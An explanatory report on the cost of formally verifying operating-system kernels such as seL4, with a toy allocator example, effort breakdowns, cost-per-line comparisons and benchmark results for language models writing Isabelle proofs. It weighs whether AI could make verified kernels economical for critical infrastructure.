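# Whether AI-assisted proof engineering could make verified kernels economical for critical infrastructure

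## The forecast and what a verified kernel is

An operating-system kernel is the program that has full control of a computer's hardware and that all its other software depends on. It shares out memory and processor time and keeps programs out of one another's data, so a bug in the kernel can undo every protection in the software running on it. A verified kernel comes with a mathematical proof that its code matches a precise description of what it should do, and a computer has checked every step of that proof. The best-known example is seL4, whose developers in Sydney completed the main proof in 2009. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes it as the first kernel with a machine-checked proof of correct implementation, and it now runs in security- and safety-critical systems.

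That proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of code, a price that most products cannot carry. Several researchers, companies and government agencies now expect artificial intelligence, and large language models in particular, to bring it down. Applied to critical infrastructure, meaning power grids, waterworks and other plant under computer control, the forecast is a chain of claims:

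1. Language models write most of the proofs.
2. Proofs about new kernels become cheap, and so do proofs about ports (versions of a kernel for other processors) and about whole systems built on a kernel.
3. Makers of control equipment build verified kernels into their products.
4. Utilities buy those products and run them.

The forecast requires several steps to succeed, and any of them could fail. For example, models might write excellent proofs that no equipment maker has a reason to pay for. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists the barriers to verified software in general as missing tools, the cost of using existing tools, and lack of adoption of verified code. It predicts that more advanced AI will help with many of these barriers but not all.

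### What the proof is about

A specification is a mathematical statement of what software must do. Code is functionally correct if it meets its specification for every possible input. Testing cannot establish that, because nobody can try every input. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, compares a unit test to an experiment, in that a pass shows only that the code worked under the conditions of that run, and the code may still fail on an untried input.

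A toy kernel shows what a proof does instead. Suppose it hands out memory in fixed-size pages. Its state has two parts: a set F of free pages, and a record, own, that lists the owner of each page already handed out. One operation, alloc(a), gives a page to application a. Its specification reads:

- if F is empty, return an error and change nothing;
- otherwise pick some page p in F, remove p from F, and record a as the owner of p.

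The kernel is safe only if no page is ever both free and owned. In symbols, F ∩ dom(own) = ∅, where dom(own) is the set of pages that have an owner. This condition is an invariant, meaning that every operation must preserve it. If it holds before a call to alloc, it also holds afterward. When F is empty, alloc changes nothing. Otherwise, alloc moves page p from F to dom(own) and leaves every other page where it was, so the two sets still have no page in common. If the invariant also holds when the machine starts, and every other operation preserves it, then it holds for as long as the kernel runs.

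Suppose the programmer forgets to remove p from F. The first call works, and the application gets a page it can use. On some later call, the kernel gives the same page to a second application, and each application can then overwrite the other's data. A test that calls alloc once will pass, but the proof cannot be completed because p is now in both sets.

For a real kernel, such reasoning runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than anyone could check by eye. People therefore write it in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The seL4 proofs use Isabelle/HOL, and Lean and Rocq are also widely used.

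### The layers of the seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel: its designers kept only a few services in the kernel, chiefly memory protection, scheduling and message passing, and moved everything else, such as device drivers and file systems, into ordinary programs outside it. This is a large part of why anyone could verify it at all. The verifiers also did not try to leap from mathematics to machine code in one step. They worked through four descriptions of the same kernel, each more detailed than the last. The right-hand column shows what each would contain for the toy kernel.

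| Layer | What it settles | Free pages in the toy kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each kernel call does | A set, F |
| Executable specification | Data structures and algorithms | A list, from which the kernel takes the first entry |
| C code | Layout in memory | Records that each hold the address of the next |
| Binary | Instructions for the processor | Reads and writes at those addresses |

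Gernot Heiser, the computer scientist whose group built seL4, describes the kernel's executable specification as essentially a program in Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation (*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, microkerneldude blog, 2016). The verifiers could have compiled that program, but the guarantee would then have depended on the Haskell compiler, which is about ten times the size of seL4, and on a large supporting library. So they wrote the kernel again in C and proved that version too, and later proved that the machine code matches the C.

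A refinement proof connects each layer to the one above. It starts with a relation R between abstract states and the detailed states that represent them. In the toy kernel, R(s, t) could hold when the linked list in memory state t has no loops and contains exactly the pages in the set F of abstract state s. The proof must show that whenever R(s, t) holds and the code can move from t to t′, the specification allows a move from s to some s′ for which R(s′, t′) holds. Applying this at each step matches every run of the code to a run that the specification allows. The code may make choices that the specification leaves open. For example, if the specification is "pick some page", the kernel may take the first page on the list.

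The refinement proof is useful because any property that holds for every run the specification allows also holds for the code. Developers can prove security properties of the specification, which describes the kernel in terms of sets and access rights, and refinement extends those properties to the C code and then to the binary. seL4's project documentation lists three of them. Integrity means that an application cannot modify data without authorisation, availability means that it cannot interfere with other applications' access to resources, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn other applications' information without permission.

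Proving confidentiality takes extra care because the specification must not leave the kernel any choice that could reveal a secret. For example, if the specification lets the kernel pick any free page, code that picks the page based on one application's secret still satisfies it. Another application that receives the page then learns something about that secret from which page it got.

These theorems also depend on how an engineer sets up the system. Integrity between two components holds only if neither has write access to the other. For some configurations, the developers have also proved that a start-up program correctly sets up the intended access rights from a description of them. Proof coverage also varies by processor. Proofcraft (2026), the company that does much of the current proof work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026 and has just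 started work on verified initialisation for them.

seL4's developers say nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. People have found defects in parts the proof doesn't cover, including boot code, assumptions about hardware, and the multicore version. This is the developers' own count, but the contrast is informative because the same team wrote and tested both the verified and the unverified code.

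### Isolation in a control device

The software in an electrical substation controller measures current and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. It also handles network protocols, a maintenance web page and event logs. The breaker logic is small and seldom changes, while the network code is large, needs frequent updates and processes input that an attacker can send. In many small devices, all this software shares one memory space, so a flaw in the web page can give an intruder control of the breaker.

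On seL4, an engineer can put each part in its own compartment and give the network code only the right to send messages to the breaker logic. An intruder who takes over the network code can send bad messages but cannot alter the breaker logic or read its memory. The breaker logic still has to reject those messages, which the kernel proof does not guarantee.

This is also the economic case for starting with the kernel. A proof about 10,000 lines of code limits the harm that any amount of unverified code beside it, such as a web server, can do. That is much more economical than proving every component correct.

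A kernel has to protect processor time as well as memory, because breaker logic that runs too late is useless. seL4 has a configuration for mixed-criticality systems, in which urgent and less important tasks share a processor. Proofcraft finished the functional-correctness proof of this configuration for RISC-V processors in June 2026 and will now adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm.

The working examples come from military aviation. DARPA (2025), the US defence research agency, traces the practical use of formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) to a 2016 demonstration on quadcopters and helicopters. The aerospace company Collins Aerospace (2025) has since run its drone mission software, unmodified, inside a virtual machine on seL4. The system completed a simulated surveillance mission with several aircraft, using real hardware in the loop. This is encouraging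 for control equipment, which runs a lot of old software that nobody wants to rewrite. But the mission was only simulated, and the project had defence funding.

A sound kernel does not guarantee a sound device, either. In a keynote at the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta argued that each component may behave exactly as proved while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

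### Who has made the forecast

The claim about cost is older than language models. In the 2016 post, Heiser put the cost of designing, building and proving seL4 at under $400 per line of code, excluding one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. Pistachio, an unverified microkernel from a similar university setting, had cost between a third and a half as much. To close the gap, Heiser proposed Cogent, a programming language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C matches the original program. People would then have to prove only the upper part of the stack and a library of basic data structures. For two file system functions, the proofs took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser was confident that within "a few years" verified software would cost no more than ordinary software.

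Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The two functions came to 500 lines of Cogent, and Heiser wrote that proof effort grows roughly with the square of code size. If so, effort per line rises in proportion to size, and a 500-line sample would take far less effort per line than a whole kernel even if Cogent had saved nothing. Heiser warned against reading too much into such small pieces. The file systems also used about twice as much processor time as versions written by hand in C.

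DARPA's 42-month PROVERS programme has a more modest aim. When a programmer changes verified code, the old proof usually stops checking, and somebody has to repair it. PROVERS is meant to reduce that repair work, guide engineers towards designs that are easier to prove correct, and make formal methods usable by non-specialists. It grew out of PEARLS, an earlier DARPA project that applied machine learning to writing and maintaining proofs. A red team attacks the systems PROVERS produces, and a separate research centre measures the results.

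Collins Aerospace leads the PROVERS team that works on seL4. In its slides, Collins Aerospace (2025) explains that ordinary engineers have stayed away from formal methods because the tools scale poorly and assume expert users, few come with commercial support, and the work needs special skills. Under Collins Aerospace's (2024) division of labour, the University of Kansas works on AI-enhanced proof repair and Proofcraft works on making the seL4 proofs more general. If PROVERS succeeds, engineers will still maintain proofs, but with less effort and training. DARPA's programme summary includes no target price.

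Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, went much further in December 2025. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) starts from the premise that, for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them. Language models were already getting good at writing proofs under expert guidance, and Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years. Writing proofs is an unusually good task for a model that makes things up, because the proof assistant rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. AI would also raise the demand for proofs, since somebody has to check the code that models write, and Kleppmann would rather have a proof than a human review.

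Events since then have supported the part of the forecast about proof writing. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when the coding agent Claude Code was new, reported that the agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a human to manage the project. By October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) had reported machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which Claude produced in a collaboration with the company Theorem. This is the best evidence so far that models can produce proofs in bulk.

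It is weaker evidence about kernels, because the proofs cover particular security properties. For instance, one proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Functional correctness requires much more. The toy kernel that gives one page to two applications is faulty even if it never crashes.

The replies to such forecasts mostly accept that models can write proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, writing for a company that sells verification, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. Kleppmann had said much the same, but thought a specification was much quicker to write than a proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made verification mainstream but objects to the label "formally verified software".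 Keles argues that people trusted that label on seL4 because reviewers had studied the work and others had built on it. Models now produce so many proofs that few will get that scrutiny, so Keles wants anyone who claims software is verified to state which properties have been proved and what the proof assumes.

Most of this argument concerns software in general. ARIA, a British research funding agency, comes closer to utilities with its Safeguarded AI programme, which envisages control systems for physical equipment that carry quantitative guarantees of correctness and safe failure. That is a funder's goal, and it doesn't explain why an equipment maker would pay for such guarantees. Kleppmann suspects that once proofs are affordable, the last obstacle will be cultural, because people will still have to notice that they can afford them. But he also points out in the same essay that users,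 not developers, bear the cost of bugs. If that holds for control equipment, a manufacturer that pays nothing when a substation fails gains little from even a cheap proof, unless its customers or their regulators ask for one.

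## Where the effort went in the seL4 proofs

A language model that writes proof scripts saves only the time people would have spent writing them. How much that could reduce the cost of a new kernel depends on how the seL4 team spent its 20 person-years. The team's own paper, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014), gives the fullest account, breaking the effort down by task in person-years (py) and person-months (pm).

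The seL4 team measured the effort for several of the later proofs by going through every contributor's work week by week. They call their other figures, including the 20 person-years for the main proof, rough and conservative estimates.

| Work | Effort | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel design and Haskell prototype | 2 py | Estimate |
| C code | 2 pm | Estimate |
| Reusable frameworks, tools and proof libraries | 9 py | Estimate |
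| Abstract specification | 4 pm | Estimate |
| Executable specification | 3 pm | Estimate |
| Proof linking the executable to the abstract specification | 8 py | Estimate |
| Proof linking the C code to the executable specification | 3 py | Estimate |
| Proof of a hand-optimised route for messages | 5 pm | Weekly count |
| Integrity proof | 7.4 pm | Weekly count |
| Confidentiality proof | 40.7 pm | Weekly count |
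| Model of access rights, with a proof linking it to the abstract specification | 24.4 pm | Weekly count |
| Proof linking the binary to the C code | 2 py | Estimate |

The rows add up to about 31 person-years. The 20 person-years usually quoted cover functional correctness down to the C code but exclude the security theorems and verification of the binary.

Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The correctness proof took 20.5 person-years, including 9 spent on work that later projects can reuse, such as libraries of proved facts about the fixed-size numbers that processors compute with. About 11 person-years went into refinement proofs specific to seL4.

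The seven months recorded for the two specifications understate the work they took. The team generated the executable specification automatically from the Haskell prototype, so its three months went into setting up the translator, and the 2 person-years for the prototype include the design work. The team also corrected the abstract specification many times as the proofs exposed mistakes, and the proof figures probably include that time.

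Estimates of the total effort vary. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010) puts the project at around 25 person-years, including about 12 on the kernel proof. That total includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. Slides from NICTA (2010), the Australian research institute where the team worked, attribute another 10 person-years to formal frameworks.

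In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), Heiser complains that researchers still quote 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof as the effort of verifying seL4. He corrects these figures to 11 person-years and 165,000 lines, excluding the lines that software generated. His own research group, Trustworthy Systems, has added to the confusion by listing all 200,000 lines as manually written in its *Proof Statistics*.

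### Why invariants cost so much

Two refinement proofs took up the 11 person-years of proof work specific to seL4. The proof from the abstract to the executable specification took 8 person-years, and the proof from the executable specification to the C code took 3. Klein and colleagues attribute 80% of the effort on the first proof to establishing invariants and 20% to showing that the two specifications correspond. Invariants therefore took about 6.4 person-years, more than half of the total.

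The toy kernel from the previous section shows where such effort goes. Its alloc takes the first page off a list, L, that must contain exactly the pages in the set F. Suppose L is [3, 3, 5] and F is {3, 5}. Allocating page 3 leaves [3, 5] in L but only {5} in F, so the two no longer match.

The proof needs a further invariant, that no page appears on L twice, and every operation has to preserve it. Suppose free(a, p) lets application a give back page p by putting it at the front of L. This creates no duplicate as long as p was not already on L. If a owns p, the earlier invariant F ∩ dom(own) = ∅ guarantees that. If the code does not check that a owns p, an application could return the same page twice, and this step of the proof cannot be completed. Missing checks on input from applications were among the main algorithmic bugs that the upper refinement exposed in seL4.

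A real microkernel has far more conditions and operations, and they depend on one another. Heiser's 2025 microkerneldude post jokingly defines a microkernel as what remains after designers have removed all the easy parts. Almost every part of seL4 affects almost every other, so code anywhere in the kernel may break a condition on one data structure. This is probably not unique to seL4, since a team that tried to verify a version of Unix at UCLA in the late 1970s also found that reasoning about invariants took up most of its proof effort.

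The lower refinement took less effort, partly by design. The team's framework for C let them avoid proving any invariants about the C code itself, and they kept the Haskell prototype close to C. A more abstract prototype would have shifted effort to the lower refinement. According to Heiser's 2016 post on microkerneldude, the verifiers preferred the upper refinement and pushed as much of the work into it as they could.

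Proof effort also grows faster than the size of the specification. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues found in *Productivity for proof engineering* (2014) that effort in person-weeks rises linearly with lines of proof across nine projects connected with seL4. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues found in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015) that lines of proof grow with the square of the statement's size, measured by the number of distinct definitions it uses. A statement twice as large would therefore need about four times the effort.

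This pattern describes finished proofs and can't yet be used to estimate the cost of new ones. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the multiplier differs widely between projects. The fit is also much weaker in most cases unless one ignores definitions that appear in a statement but not in its proof. An engineer can only guess which definitions those are before the proof exists.

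If the square law holds, splitting a system into k independent modules of equal size should divide the proof effort by k. A specification of size S takes effort cS², so k modules of size S/k take k · c(S/k)² = cS²/k in total. Heiser offers this as a deliberate simplification that omits the effort of proving that the modules work together. He doubts that it helps with seL4, whose parts depend on each other too much to separate.

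The square law also means that lines of proof per line of code, a ratio researchers often use to compare kernels, can be misleading. The ratio is about 19 for seL4 and 6 for SeKVM, another verified system, but SeKVM's specification is also much shorter, at 1,700 lines against seL4's 4,900. Dividing thousands of lines of proof by the square of thousands of lines of specification gives 24/1.7² ≈ 8.3 for SeKVM and 165/4.9² ≈ 6.9 for seL4, so SeKVM's apparent advantage disappears. Two systems are too few to establish which method is more efficient, but the usual ratio is clearly no evidence that kernel proofs now take less effort.

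### Why the security proofs were cheaper

Once the correctness proof was done, proving integrity took only 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving it directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

In the toy kernel, integrity requires that application b keeps all its pages when application a asks for one. The proof takes a few lines on the abstract specification. The operation takes one page p from F and changes only that page's owner. Any page q that belongs to b has an owner, so q is not in F, by the invariant F ∩ dom(own) = ∅. So q and p are different pages, and q still belongs to b.

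In C, the kernel writes to memory addresses, and ownership is a pattern of bytes. A verifier would have to show that the write lands in the record for p, that this record doesn't overlap the one for q, and that the linked list is intact. The refinement proof already establishes these facts, so the short argument about sets also holds for the code.

The factor of ten is an informed guess, because nobody has proved integrity directly on the C code. Only a team that has already completed the refinement proof saves this effort, so a team that wanted only integrity could not prove it with seven months' work.

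Confidentiality was harder. It took 40.7 pm, half of which went into revising earlier work. The confidentiality proofs took 20.4 pm. Removing choices from the abstract specification and repairing the correctness proofs to match took 18.5 pm, and changing the scheduler so that its decisions could not leak information took 1.8 pm. The equivalent change in the toy kernel would be to replace "pick some page" with "take the page that an application returned most recently". The specification would then have to record the order in which pages came back, and proofs that treated F as a plain set would need changing.

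The proof about the binary took roughly two person-years, though this is one of the less precise figures. Two people at different institutions worked on it over 20 months alongside other work. Automatic solvers do much of the proving, so most of the human effort presumably went into building the tools.

### The price per line and the estimate for a new kernel

The kernel and its correctness proof took 22.7 person-years, which Klein and colleagues convert to $362 per line of code. They expect that a similar proof for a new kernel, using the same methods, would take 6 person-years instead of 11. Writing the kernel would add 2 person-years, for a total of 8, or $127 per line.

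This is the most useful baseline for judging what language models could save, because it leaves out tools that already exist. It is also a judgement by the people who did the work, and they give no breakdown of the five person-years they expect to save. Klein had earlier estimated 10 person-years, "maybe 8", if the same team did the job. A manufacturer starting with newly hired proof engineers should expect to pay more. In a 2025 microkerneldude post, Heiser doubts that anyone will soon verify a kernel truly like seL4 at significantly lower cost, which is somewhat at odds with the estimate.

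Whether 8 py is expensive depends on the comparison. SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the number of lines of code, gives 4 py for an ordinary kernel of this size, so verification would double the effort. It would quadruple the 2 py that the team allows for writing the kernel. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2017 that formal verification costs about five times as much as good ordinary engineering. That roughly matches the ratio of the original 22.7 py, including tools, to SLOCCount's 4 py.

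The dollar figures are less reliable than the person-year figures. Klein's 2010 estimate was $700 per line for 25 person-years, almost double the 2014 estimate for only slightly more effort. Most of the drop must come from a lower assumed cost per person-year rather than higher productivity.

The figure of under $400 in Heiser's 2016 microkerneldude post excludes tools, but the $362 covers all 22.7 person-years, including the 9 spent on tools. Without those 9, the same rate gives about $220.

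### The $1,000 rule of thumb

Klein and colleagues compare these costs with an industry rule of thumb that software certified to EAL6 costs $1,000 per line. EAL6 is the second-highest of seven levels in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. Trustworthy Systems calculates that seL4 would have cost about $8.7 million at that rate. The team concludes that its proof was cheaper than conventional high-assurance certification and gave stronger guarantees.

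The rule has little evidence behind it. Klein's 2010 paper takes it from Hart (2004), *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World*, which states in one sentence, with no calculation, that the costs of "such validations" approach $1,000 per line. That phrase covers both a flight-safety validation that Green Hills Software had completed and an EAL6 or EAL7 certification that was still under way, so the certification's final cost could not yet have been known. Bill Hart worked for Green Hills, which sells an operating system called INTEGRITY, and his paper argues against using Linux in military radios. A high price per line helps that argument, because Linux is far too large to validate at such a price.

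People have since attached the number to a wider range of work. Hart wrote about validation, but *Verification and seL4*, a set of lecture slides by Heiser (2023), attributes to Green Hills a price for design, implementation, evaluation and certification. Whichever version is right, the price includes work that has no counterpart in seL4's $362. Ganssle (2008) reports in *Integrity at EAL6+* that INTEGRITY spent three years in certification, and the US National Security Agency spent two years trying to break into it with access to its source code.

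Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because the Common Criteria mostly concern security properties and verification is only one part of certification. But Klein argues that proving full functional correctness should be no easier than proving one particular security property, and that no other part of certification costs as much as verification. That may be true, but Klein gives no figures for the other parts. The comparison makes it plausible that the seL4 proof was not unusually expensive for high-assurance software, but it does not show that a certified seL4 would cost less than a certified competitor. An equipment maker whose customers demand a certificate would still have to pay for the evaluation.

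### The tasks inside "proof effort"

What the team recorded as proof effort covers at least four kinds of work, all of which appear in the toy example:

- finding invariants, such as noticing that the list must never contain a page twice;
- stating lemmas, the intermediate facts that break a large proof into manageable pieces (for example, that taking the first page off a list without duplicates removes that page altogether);
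- writing proof scripts, the commands that lead Isabelle through the proof of each lemma;
- changing the code or the specification when a proof fails, such as adding the missing ownership check, and then repairing whatever proofs the change breaks.

The 80% for invariants covers finding each invariant, stating it, and writing scripts to prove that every operation preserves it. The published figures do not separate these tasks. A model that can complete a proof script for a given lemma could remove much of the effort if most of the 6.4 person-years went into routine preservation proofs, but much less if most went into working out what the invariants should be.

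The split can't be recovered from the project's records either. According to Klein and colleagues in 2017, nobody logged which proofs each engineer was working on at any given time, though new projects could do so. Line counts are a poor substitute, because an invariant that took a month to find may add a single line to the finished proof, and a failed attempt may leave no trace. The linear relation that Staples and colleagues found holds for whole projects and for individual engineers, so it doesn't separate time spent thinking from time spent typing.

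There are counts of the changes made to code and specifications, but few figures for the time they took. The upper refinement led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. Roughly half fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof more convenient. The lower refinement exposed 144 bugs in the C code and led to 54 further changes that made the proof easier. Klein and colleagues estimated the effort for only two large design changes made during the original project, which together took about 2.5 to 3 person-years of proof work, some of it on new features. Some of the remaining repair time may not be in the proof figures. The process diagram in NICTA's *3 Years After L4 Verified* (2012) shows bugs going back to the operating-system team to fix, and the 2 person-years for the Haskell prototype cover all phases of the project.

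Klein and colleagues believe they could not have finished the proof in the time they had without the freedom to rearrange code in discussion with the kernel's designers. Anyone verifying a kernel already used in products, whether with an AI model or by hand, would have much less of that freedom.

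## How language models write seL4 proofs and how often they succeed

Researchers have tested language models mainly on writing proof scripts for lemmas that somebody has already stated, which is one part of proof effort. The seL4 proofs suit such tests because they are public and Isabelle can check any number of scripts automatically. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test, in which a system using a language model that is tiny by current standards proved 77.6% of a large sample of seL4 theorems. Larger models have since done better on other proofs. In September 2026, two researchers published a proof of an entire small kernel, and AI agents had helped them write the proof.

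### A theorem about swapping capabilities

seL4 controls access with capabilities, tokens that each give the holder certain rights over one object, such as a page of memory or a thread. The kernel keeps capabilities in slots, and an internal operation called cap_swap exchanges the contents of two slots. He and colleagues' main example is a theorem about this operation, cap_swap_valid_objs. According to the theorem, if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (references to things that are no longer there) before a swap, it contains none afterwards. The corresponding claim in the toy kernel is that alloc never leaves a page both free and owned. In both cases an operation preserves an invariant, and proofs about invariants were the largest cost in seL4.

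Verifiers write such a claim as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before command C runs, condition Q holds afterwards. Here Q is valid_objs, the seL4 proofs' name for the absence of dangling pointers. P is valid_objs plus four conditions on the two capabilities, such as that each is valid.

The proof works backwards from Q. A swap writes one capability into the first slot, writes the other into the second slot, and then updates some records. Let wp(C, Q) be the weakest condition that guarantees Q after C, meaning the one that demands no more than necessary. For two commands in sequence,

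wp(C₁; C₂, Q) = wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q)).

The verifier works backward from the last command, finding what must hold before each one. The theorem follows if P implies the condition found for the first command. An Isabelle proof command, also named wp, does most of this automatically if the library already has a lemma about each smaller operation.

The human proof is three lines long. The first replaces the name cap_swap with its definition, which exposes the separate writes. The second applies wp repeatedly, with a lemma called set_cap_valid_objs about the effect of a single write, and uses Isabelle's simplifier whenever wp can't make progress. The third, "done", ends the proof.

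He and colleagues gave this theorem to two general-purpose models from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, with web search turned off so they could not look up the answer. Both models recognised that the theorem came from seL4, but neither proved it. One script began exactly as the human proof does but then ran wp without the lemma about single writes, which left seven goals unproved. The other script named that lemma but opened with hoare_seq_ext, a rule that the library does not contain. He and colleagues sent Isabelle's error messages back to the models for several rounds, but the new scripts also failed.

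One theorem is a weak test, and the models had no tools for searching the library or inspecting a half-finished proof. Still, the example illustrates why seL4 is awkward for a general model. The mathematics is shallow, but the proof depends on the exact name of one lemma among tens of thousands and on how a command behaves that hardly anyone outside the project uses.

### Searching for a proof one step at a time

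He and colleagues' system works from the proof state, which is the list of remaining goals and the assumptions available for each, rather than requesting a whole proof from a model. Isabelle computes this state, but it does not appear in the script. Most seL4 scripts are lists of commands, so a model trained only on their text learns from the commands without the goals they act on.

To supply the missing information, the researchers replayed 26,081 human proofs in Isabelle and recorded the state before every step. This gave them 181,887 pairs of a state and the step a person took next. They used the pairs to fine-tune, or further train, two small open models. The better one was a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They chose small models because the search requires a huge number of suggestions, so each one has to take little computation.

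Given a new theorem, the system repeats the following steps:

1. It picks up to five promising proof states, and the model suggests 128 possible next steps for each.
2. Isabelle tries every suggestion. Simple rules then try to repair the ones it rejects.
3. Other tools look for counterexamples to the goals that remain, and the system drops any state with a false goal. It also drops duplicates.
4. The system ranks the surviving states and returns to step 1 with the best ones.

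If the search reaches its limit without finding a proof, the system passes the 16 best proof states to Sledgehammer, the Isabelle tool that sends goals to conventional automatic provers, with 60 seconds for each attempt. Sledgehammer can sometimes prove the goals that remain even when it could not have proved the original theorem.

The repair rules in step 2 are crude but useful. In the capability example, the model might pick the right definition, cap_swap_def, but attach it to a command that tries to finish the whole proof at once. The rules keep the definition and try it with the 12 most common commands, one of which gives the first line of the human proof. If the model names a lemma that doesn't exist, the rules substitute real lemmas with similar spelling. He and colleagues looked at 77 theorems for which all of the model's first suggestions were invalid, so the search would have ended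 immediately without repair. With repair, the system proved about a quarter of them.

The counterexample tools in step 3 rule out proof steps that lead to false goals. In the toy kernel, suppose a step throws away the assumption that application a owns page p and leaves the goal "after free(a, p), no page appears on the list twice". If the list is [3] and p is 3, the result is [3, 3], so the goal is false and further searching cannot prove it. Isabelle's QuickCheck tool finds such cases by trying random values, and another tool, Nitpick, searches small finite examples systematically. For one seL4 theorem about overflow in signed addition, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicate states, and counterexamples ruled out about half of the rest. The filtering saves time but did not directly raise the success rate.

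For the ranking in step 4, the system uses the model's own confidence. If the model gave probabilities p₁, …, p_L to the L steps that led to a state, the state's score is

(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L.

Dividing by L keeps the search from favoring short paths. A path of four steps, each with probability 0.5, scores −0.69, while a single step with probability 0.4 scores −0.92, so the system continues from the longer path. Without the division, the longer path would score −2.77, and the system would continue from the shorter one.

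### Results on seL4

He and colleagues tested the system on three sets of theorems kept out of the training data. Two are random samples from the whole project, and the third comes from three parts of the project left out of training entirely, including the proofs about system start-up. The system proved 77.6% of the theorems overall, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone.

Results on the parts excluded from training are a better guide to new work, because in a random sample the model has already trained on each theorem's neighbours, including later ones whose proofs use that theorem. On the excluded parts, the system proved 69.8% of theorems and Sledgehammer proved 40.9%, so the system kept most of its advantage. The same model also did better than Sledgehammer on four other collections. On one about x86 processor instructions, it proved 65.1% of the theorems and Sledgehammer proved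 32.6%, but its lead on the other three was under 10 percentage points.

These percentages are approximate. He and colleagues count 2,167 proved theorems and 692 unsolved ones, which gives 76% overall. Their counts for one of the random samples give 80%, but their results table lists 89%. Neither discrepancy changes the comparison with Sledgehammer.

A more serious problem with the headline figure is that most seL4 theorems have short proofs. The system succeeded about 20% of the time when the human proof was longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. That works out to an average human proof of about three lines for the theorems it proved and 16 for those it didn't.

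The share of lines is a better guide to how much labor the system could save. Staples and colleagues found that effort rises in proportion to lines of proof, so if the system could take over 36.2% of the work on the refinement proofs specific to seL4, it would save about 4 of the 11 person-years. But proof engineers already have Sledgehammer, which covers 15% of the lines by itself, so the language model and its search would save only about 2.3 more person-years. Even this estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that all proof effort goes into writing scripts.

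The system took 139 minutes on average to find a proof, but a few very slow searches account for most of that average. It found 58% of its proofs within ten minutes and 81% within two hours. Machine time at this scale costs little compared with an engineer's time, and an engineer can leave the search running overnight.

### The 79.8% effort saving

He and colleagues also report that their system reduces the effort of writing proofs by 79.8% when people and AI work together, but no engineers took part in the experiment. The researchers gave the system the opening lines of existing human proofs and recorded how much of each proof it needed to finish the rest. A theorem counts as a 100% saving if the system needed no help, 70% if it needed the first 30% of the lines, and zero if it never finished.

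Of the 79.8%, 77.6 percentage points come from theorems that the system could already prove alone, and help from the human proof adds only 2.2. Even when given half of the human proof, the system completed only 79.2% of the theorems. The measure also gives a one-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line proof. It is therefore little more than the original success rate, and the 36.2% of lines is a better estimate of the work saved.

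The opening lines were also unusually helpful because they came from proofs people had already finished. An engineer working on a new lemma may well write ten lines that lead nowhere. A trial would have to time engineers proving unproved lemmas with and without the system.

Giving the system the first half of a human proof helped only a little, which suggests that most failures did not come from trouble finding the right opening. In the two sets with the relevant logs, 96% of failed searches got past ten steps before the budget ran out. In the remaining set, Sledgehammer finished none of the 241 unsolved theorems when run on their leftover goals.

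Isabelle rejected about 70% of the steps that the model tried on those 241 theorems. In 61% of the rejections, the step used a lemma, command or constant that did not exist in that part of the project. In another 18%, the command did not fit the goal. He et al. conclude that the model needs to identify available lemmas more accurately and plan further ahead.

Poor knowledge of the library also makes some successful proofs longer than necessary. For a theorem about memory faults, the human proof is a single compound command that uses lemmas people had prepared for the purpose. The system did not use those lemmas and produced a 29-step proof. Isabelle accepts both, but an engineer repairing the proof later would much prefer the short one.

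### How much depends on the tools around the model

He et al. replaced their fine-tuned model with a general one, DeepSeek v3.2, and tested it on 200 of the theorems. It proved 5.5% when writing proofs directly, 12.5% with the search added, 33% when also shown similar steps and relevant lemmas, and 52% with Sledgehammer as well. The complete system with the fine-tuned model proved 70% of the same theorems.

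The same model thus did more than nine times as well with better tools and no extra training. This is a reason not to conclude much from the failures of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on the capability theorem, where they had few of those tools. Training made at least as much difference for the small models. Mistral with the search proved none of the theorems before fine-tuning, and it proved 59.8% afterwards, even without Sledgehammer.

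Running a general model through this kind of search cost about $4.10 per theorem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that small local models also suit organisations that cannot send their code to an outside company. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, AutoReal-Prover, which proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%).

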